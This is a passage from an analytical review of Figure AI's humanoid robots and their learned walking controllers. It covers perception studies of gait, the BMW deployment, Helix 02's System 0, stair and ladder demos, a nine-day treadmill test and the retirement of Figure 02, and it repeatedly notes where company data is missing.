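The closest experiment on gait, described in the review *Is it the real deal?*, altered three features of animated characters' walks, including jerkiness and the timing of the limbs. As each feature became more natural, viewers rated the characters as more human, more familiar and less eerie. The ratings showed no sign of an uncanny valley, the unease that people may feel at something almost but not quite human. They were also much the same for a realistic figure and a plain mannequin, which suggests that a robot without a human face could benefit from a more natural gait. However, in another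 experiment described in the review, movement made characters more acceptable whether it was natural or distorted. If that holds for robots, a fairly stiff walk might be acceptable too.

More lifelike movement doesn't always look more natural on a robot. In *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies* (2025), 49 online viewers compared 18 videos of a four-legged robot whose spine moved in different ways. Two of the four moving-spine strategies looked less natural overall than keeping the spine fixed. One of these two ranked first when the robot trotted, so how natural a movement looks can depend on the gait. Arm swing could likewise look natural at one walking speed and excessive at another.

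Comparisons between different robots are difficult to interpret. *Walking in the uncanny valley* criticises an earlier experiment that used videos of 13 robots doing different things, because differences in their design could hide the effect of movement. *Perception of gait patterns that deviate from normal and symmetric biped locomotion* avoids this problem by using a simulated walker whose speed, symmetry and rolling foot shape could be changed separately. Viewers then rated how impaired or uncanny each walk looked. Figure's footage of its old and new walks also keeps the body the same, but viewers can't tell which of the many changes in gait made the difference.

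People can also like how a robot moves without trusting it. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged how human-like a robot's handwriting movements were, then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average preference for human-like behaviour was 3.76, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 4.0, which is above the neutral value of 3. Average trust was 3.24, with an interval of about 2.8 to 3.7. That interval includes 3, so the group may not have leaned towards trust. They might have answered differently about a full-size humanoid walking towards them.

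## The record of Figure's robots from 2025 to late 2026

The laboratory studies of gait and how viewers respond to it did not include Figure's robots, so the company's later record is the main evidence of how those robots walk outside short videos. After March 2025, Figure published operating hours, distances and the first results of a long endurance test. Nearly all of these numbers come from the company or its chief executive, and none is a fall rate.

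### Eleven months at BMW

Figure 02 robots spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding robots. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded. Figure estimates that the robots took over 1.2 million steps and covered over 200 miles.

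A robot working ten hours a day, five days a week, would take 25 weeks to reach 1,250 hours, which fits the six months of daily running that Figure mentions. The total therefore probably comes from one robot working at a time.

The robots averaged only 16 steps a minute and 27 centimetres per step, so they spent most of each shift standing or making small adjustments. Each cycle used three parts, so 90,000 parts make about 30,000 cycles, each with roughly 40 steps and 11 metres of walking. A robot hardly needs to roll from heel to toe in steps that short, so even with the learned walk, this job would have tested accurate foot placement much more than a natural gait.

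Figure doesn't say whether the robots at BMW used the learned walk it announced in March 2025. It writes that the task required "precise yet adaptive locomotion", which describes the task, not the controller. Figure started to retire Figure 02 after releasing Figure 03, which it unveiled in October 2025. If the deployment ended around then, it began in late 2024, and the robots could have switched to the learned walk partway through. But Figure was still replacing hand-engineered whole-body control in January 2026, and a company may prefer not to change a working controller on a customer's production line. The BMW deployment therefore can't count as evidence for the learned walk.

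The robots' hardware failed most often in the forearm, where a circuit board in a cramped, hot space passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure removed this board and the moving cables from Figure 03. The legs evidently failed less often than the forearms, but Figure gives no failure counts. It calls hardware failures "minimal" overall and doesn't mention falls.

Figure had set three targets for the job. The robot had to finish a cycle within 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, and place all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles. It also had to get through each shift without a person pausing or resetting it. Assembly Magazine noted that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these targets. The published totals of 1,250 hours and 30,000 cycles average 150 seconds per cycle, well above the target, but they don't show whether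 the robots missed it because the hours may include waits for the rest of the line.

In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka announced a project to give Figure 03 a new task at the same plant. BMW's decision to continue is modest evidence that the first robots were useful, or at least promising, but we can infer little from it about their gait.

### From a walking policy to System 0

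The walk Figure showed in March 2025 came from a network that only controlled walking. In January 2026, Figure announced Helix 02, a model that controls the whole body, including the hands. In a demonstration of the model, a robot walked around a kitchen while it emptied and refilled a dishwasher. Ngo (2026) dated the demonstration to January 27 in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*.

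Walking and handling objects are hard to separate because each disturbs the other. If a 70-kilogram robot holds 5 kilograms of dishes 40 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 5 × 40 / 75, or about 2.7 centimetres, and the robot has to lean back or move its feet to compensate. Reaching further out with the dishes moves the combined centre of mass further forward. Older controllers often avoided the problem by stopping the robot before each reach and stabilising its body before the next step.

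Helix 02 divides the work among three networks that run at different speeds:

1. System 2 interprets the scene and any spoken instruction, and sets a goal such as carrying the bowls to the counter.
2. System 1 combines that goal with the camera images, touch sensors and proprioception. It outputs a target for every joint, 200 times a second.
3. System 0 converts the targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced.

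System 0 therefore issues five commands for every target it receives from System 1. If a foot lands slightly early or a bowl weighs more than expected, System 0 can react within about a millisecond, without waiting for a new target.

This speed limits how large the network can be. System 0 has 10 million parameters. If it uses each one about once per command, it performs roughly 10 billion multiplications a second, which an onboard chip can handle. A network of several billion parameters would need hundreds of times as much computation at the same rate. System 0 is still large for a walking controller. The policy that controlled the four-legged robot in Tsuruhara and colleagues' shoe experiment had about 190,000 parameters.

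Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, retargeted to the robot's joints. As in 2025, Figure trained the network entirely in simulation, with varied physical properties, and then ran it on real robots. The main change is in the reward. The earlier policy learned one activity, and Figure combined imitation with rewards for speed, energy use and robustness. System 0 learned to track many kinds of human movement without separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. It learned the coordination each movement needed by practicing it.

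This makes Figure's method similar to the large-scale motion tracking that Luo and colleagues demonstrated with SONIC. In both, the walking style depends largely on the targets the tracker receives. Figure's targets come from System 1.

Figure ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel during training, about 50 times the 4,096 common in published work. At real-time speed, that many robots would collect 23 years of experience in one hour.

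Part of this scale may be needed because of the faster control rate. For the 2025 controller, Figure reported a kilohertz rate only for the torque loop that ran beneath the policy. In Helix 02, the policy itself issues commands at that rate, which makes it harder to learn which commands lead to a fall. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a reward's weight halves every 1.4 seconds at 50 steps a second, but every 0.07 seconds at 1,000. At the faster rate, a fall one second after a bad command would hardly count against it. To keep the same horizon in seconds, engineers would have to raise γ to about 0.9995, and the algorithm would still have to work out which of the thousand commands in that second caused the fall. Figure doesn't explain how it dealt with this.

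Figure also presents System 0's replacement of 109,504 lines of C++ as a sign of progress. The company still had that much hand-engineered code ten months after it announced a learned walk. A line count measures the work of writing and maintaining a program, so it doesn't show that the robot falls less often with the new controller.

In the kitchen video, unlike the 2025 footage, the robot walked while holding dishes, closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot, which requires balancing on one leg. It completed 61 actions in four minutes and, according to Figure, had no human help. If each action succeeded 95 percent of the time and any failure ended the run, only about one attempt in 23 would reach the end. At 99 percent, slightly more than half would. The robot could recover from some errors, so it didn't need to be quite that reliable, but a controller that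 often lost its balance would have been unlikely to finish.

The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts. It was also unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen layout. The dishes were plastic, and the robot walked short distances on a flat floor.

According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), Figure said in September 2026 that a newer version, Helix 2.5, had completed 237 of 420 trials of household work (56 percent) in 30 homes where it had not trained. If the trials were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 52 to 61 percent, but trials in the same home share a floor and a layout, so the real uncertainty is larger. This is far more useful evidence than a single video because it includes the failures. It does not measure walking, though,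 since a robot can fail at a chore by dropping a cup or missing a handle while standing steady. The same profile noted that nobody had independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations.

### Stairs, ramps and a ladder

Figure AI's *Ramping Figure 03 Production* reports that the first version of System 0 handled level floors well but had no information about the ground ahead. To get the robot over steps, slopes or rough ground, Figure had relied on "hand-tuned mode switches and operator intervention". Abdullahi (2026) covered the production update on April 30 in *Figure's Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*.

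A robot without cameras can handle small bumps by reacting once its foot touches them. Stairs are harder because the robot has to act before contact. On the way up, it must lift its foot higher than usual or its toe will hit the front of the step. On the way down, there is no floor at the height where its foot would normally land. A free fall from the height of an 18-centimetre step would last about 0.19 seconds, long enough for the distance between the capture point and the foot to almost double. A blind robot could prepare for steps by always lifting its feet high and bending its knees, but it would then walk less naturally on flat floors and waste energy.

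To solve this, Figure added vision to the same network. A separate model compares images from the head cameras to build a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. System 0 receives this map along with its usual readings of the joints and body motion. Figure trained the new version with reinforcement learning on thousands of randomized terrains in simulation. It reports that the trained network then worked without adjustment on real stairs in varying light, and that the robot kept the human-like gait it had on flat ground.

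This account and the 2025 post concern different controllers, which may explain why they seem to conflict. In the post, Figure described training on varied terrain and rewarding the policy for robustness to it. That policy ran on Figure 02 and only had to walk, while the first System 0 ran on Figure 03 and had to track a wide range of movements. Figure mentions randomized physical properties in System 0's training but not varied terrain. A policy trained mainly to walk could have handled rough ground better than its more general successor. Another possibility is that the 2025 terrain consisted of gentle slopes and small bumps, which would prepare a robot for a worn factory floor but not for a staircase.

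Figure had described both networks as relying on proprioception, so neither could detect a step before the robot reached it. For about three months after the Helix 02 announcement, the company's most advanced controller still needed an operator for terrain that people cross easily. Robustness to varied terrain in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a robot can walk around an ordinary building.

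Figure doesn't give a success rate for the new version either, or state the height or number of the stairs. Its claim that what System 0 learns in simulation "is what it does on hardware" is much stronger than one successful use could support. The basic result is plausible, because Olkin and colleagues' robot also climbed real stairs using cameras and a policy trained in simulation.

In August 2026, Figure's founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, released a video of a Figure 03 climbing a short ladder and described the climb as fully autonomous. On a ladder, the robot's hands and feet must share its weight, and misplacing either can cause a fall, so the climb is a better demonstration of whole-body control than of walking. TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) described the climb as slow and controlled, and noted that Figure had not published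 a success rate, the test conditions or a technical explanation.

The video comes without a success rate, so it shows only that the robot can climb that ladder at least once. Even if the filmed climb was its only attempt, one success doesn't rule out a success rate as low as 5 percent, which would produce the same result one time in twenty.

The production update is also relevant to Figure's hope of running one network on thousands of robots. By April the company had delivered more than 350 Figure 03 robots, and in November Adcock said it had "well over a thousand" on its campus, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. Figure now has a large fleet and can send new software to all of its robots at once, though both the robots and the network have changed since the ten-robot video.

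According to the factory's figures, slightly more than 80 percent of the robots passed their final inspection at the first attempt. Up to one in five therefore needed further work, which suggests how much the robots may differ. Every robot undergoes more than 80 functional tests and thousands of repetitions of exercises such as squatting and jogging. These tests should remove the worst outliers before they join the fleet, which makes the network's task easier. With a thousand robots, Figure must also have a large record of falls and repairs. It has described "alert systems" for tracing faults and software that lets a robot recover from minor ones, but it has not published how often either is used.

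### Nine days on a treadmill

On October 19, 2026, Adcock posted a time-lapse video of a Figure 03 on a treadmill. He wrote that it had walked for nine days in a row, covering 348 miles in 1.2 million steps. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026), he presented the test as a side project to push the robot until something broke and so find faults that short demonstrations miss.

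These totals, 348 miles (560 kilometres) in nine days, give an average speed of 0.72 metres per second. On average, the robot took about 93 steps a minute, each about 0.47 metres long. All About Industries' *BMW Tests Humanoid Robots in Production Line* gives a typical human walking speed of 5 kilometres an hour, or 1.39 metres per second. Adults at that pace usually take around 115 steps a minute, which makes each step about 0.72 metres long.

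| | Average speed (m/s) | Steps per minute | Step length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, including standing | 0.07 | 16 | 0.27 |
| Figure 03 on the treadmill | 0.72 | 93 | 0.47 |
| Person at an ordinary pace | 1.39 | 115 | 0.72 |

The robot walked at about half the ordinary human speed, mainly because its steps were shorter. When people slow down, they shorten their steps and reduce their step rate in roughly equal proportion. A person slowing to 0.72 metres per second would take around 83 steps a minute, each about 0.52 metres long. The robot's steps were therefore only slightly shorter and quicker than those of a person walking at the same speed. These averages don't suggest a hurried shuffle, but they don't measure whether the robot landed on its heels or pushed off with its toes.

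The step length is the most reliable of the three results because it doesn't depend on time. If the robot stood still for a tenth of the nine days, it would have walked at 0.80 metres per second and 103 steps a minute the rest of the time, but its steps would have been the same length. The rounding in "1.2 million" could change the step length by about 2 centimetres either way.

The pace was easy for this robot. OFweek's *Figure AI Edges Out Tesla Optimus With a 4.0 m/s Sprint Record* (2025) covered a clip from the previous December in which a Figure 03 ran back and forth, according to the headline at more than five times that pace. A slow pace is reasonable for an endurance test, but it puts less load on the motors and gears than fast walking would.

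The test is impressive evidence of durability. Each leg took about 600,000 strides, each with a landing, a knee bend and a push. Figure's factory tests repeat their exercises only thousands of times. The BMW robots took a similar number of steps in total, but over 1,250 hours instead of 216, and most were much shorter. There was plenty of time for a loose fastener, an overheating motor or a poorly lubricated gear to cause trouble.

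Adcock left out details needed to judge what the result shows about any one machine. Le Fil Robotique noted that Figure had not said whether a single robot walked for all nine days, or whether there were stops or repairs. Schock (2026), in *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03*, added that there was no published test protocol or maintenance log, so nobody outside Figure knows whether engineers replaced any parts. heise online's *Er läuft und läuft und läuft …* (2026) reported that nothing was known about faults. All these articles rely on Adcock's announcement, so their agreement doesn't confirm his numbers.

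In May 2026, Figure streamed an endurance test in which its robots sorted 249,560 parcels over 200 hours. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reported that three robots did the work without a single failure. According to Le Fil Robotique, each worked for three or four hours before another took over, so each robot worked for about 67 hours if they divided the time equally. The robots stood at a conveyor belt, so the work tested their arms and hands more than their legs.

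If the treadmill test involved one robot that walked for 216 hours without falling, and the risk of falling was constant, the 95 percent upper limit on its fall rate would be one fall every 72 hours. That limit is far tighter than ten robots walking for a minute could provide. But at that rate, a hundred robots each walking eight hours a day would still fall about 11 times a day in total. The limit would also apply only to conditions like those of the test.

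Those conditions were about as easy as walking gets. The belt was level, its surface never changed, and the robot carried nothing. It didn't turn, which would have loaded its hips differently and required its legs to take unequal steps. It seldom had to start, stop or change speed, and Choi and colleagues' results suggest that imitating people may hurt a robot's walking most when it accelerates. Nobody reported pushing it, and the belt wasn't soft like the gym mat on which the humanoid TOCABI fell with some of its policies. Repeating nearly the same stride 600,000 times tested the robot's joints thoroughly at a few angles but barely tested its balance.

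The robot drew its power through a cable, so the test provides no evidence about battery life or energy use. Schock says Figure 03 runs for up to five hours on a battery. At the treadmill's pace, that is about 13 kilometres per charge, so the distance covered in the test would have taken at least 43 charges. Figure could have measured the power drawn through the cable and calculated the cost of transport directly, but it published no such value.

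Guinness World Records' *Humanoid robot stuns passersby as it walks over 100 km across China* (2026) describes a walk by another company's robot, the AgiBot A2, from Suzhou to Shanghai in November. It covered 106 kilometres in just over 56 hours, or about 0.53 metres per second. Figure's robot walked more than five times as far at a higher average speed, so its test is stronger evidence that the legs last. But Guinness certified the AgiBot's record, and the robot walked through streets and crossed roads, so it had to turn and deal with changes in the surface. Its walk is therefore stronger evidence that a humanoid can keep going outdoors.

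Figure's robot was still walking when Adcock posted the video. The next day, 이 (2026) reported in *9일째 러닝머신 걷는 로봇…560km·120만 걸음 돌파* that the test was continuing, and Schock's article a week later had no newer information. None of this coverage describes how the test ended, so nine days is only a lower limit on how long the robot could walk. The ending would be the most informative part, since Adcock wanted to find out what fails. Knowing which part broke first, and whether the gait had changed before then, would show how well the controller compensates for wear.

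### The retirement of Figure 02

On September 30, 2026, shortly before the treadmill video, Figure announced that it had retired the robots it had first used to show the learned walk. As the number of Figure 03 robots grew, Figure decided the older ones were no longer worth maintaining. It melted most of the fleet in a steel furnace in Imatra, Finland, and filmed the robots jumping in. Figure wanted to protect the design of its motors and other parts, and taking each robot apart would have occupied its engineers long enough to delay Figure 04.

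Figure trained the jump much as it had trained the walk. Its engineers used stunt performers' movements as a reference and trained a new policy in simulation. The real robots practised by jumping from the second floor of a building in San Jose onto airbags. At the foundry, the team had 24 hours and six batches of molten steel, and each batch stayed liquid enough for only 20 minutes.

A jump like this depends almost entirely on take-off, because once its feet leave the edge, the robot can turn its body but can't change the path of its centre of mass. A fall of 4 metres, for example, takes about 0.9 seconds, so an error of 0.2 metres per second in forward speed moves the landing point by 18 centimetres. To hit a container of steel, the robot therefore needs fairly accurate control of its legs as it pushes off. It doesn't need to land on its feet or keep its balance afterwards, which are the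 hardest parts of an ordinary jump.

Figure wrote that the robots ran their policies "seamlessly" despite the heat and electromagnetic fields, which disabled some camera equipment. It didn't report how many jumps missed in Finland or during practice. The jumps are also a less clear case of zero-shot transfer than the walk, because engineers could watch real practice jumps and correct the simulation before the team left for Finland. They do support the narrower claim that Figure could apply human references and simulated training to a movement very different from walking.

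Only a few Figure 02 robots remain, in storage at the company's headquarters. To measure the 2025 walk on the hardware Figure trained it for, an outside team would need access to one of these robots and to the original neural network.
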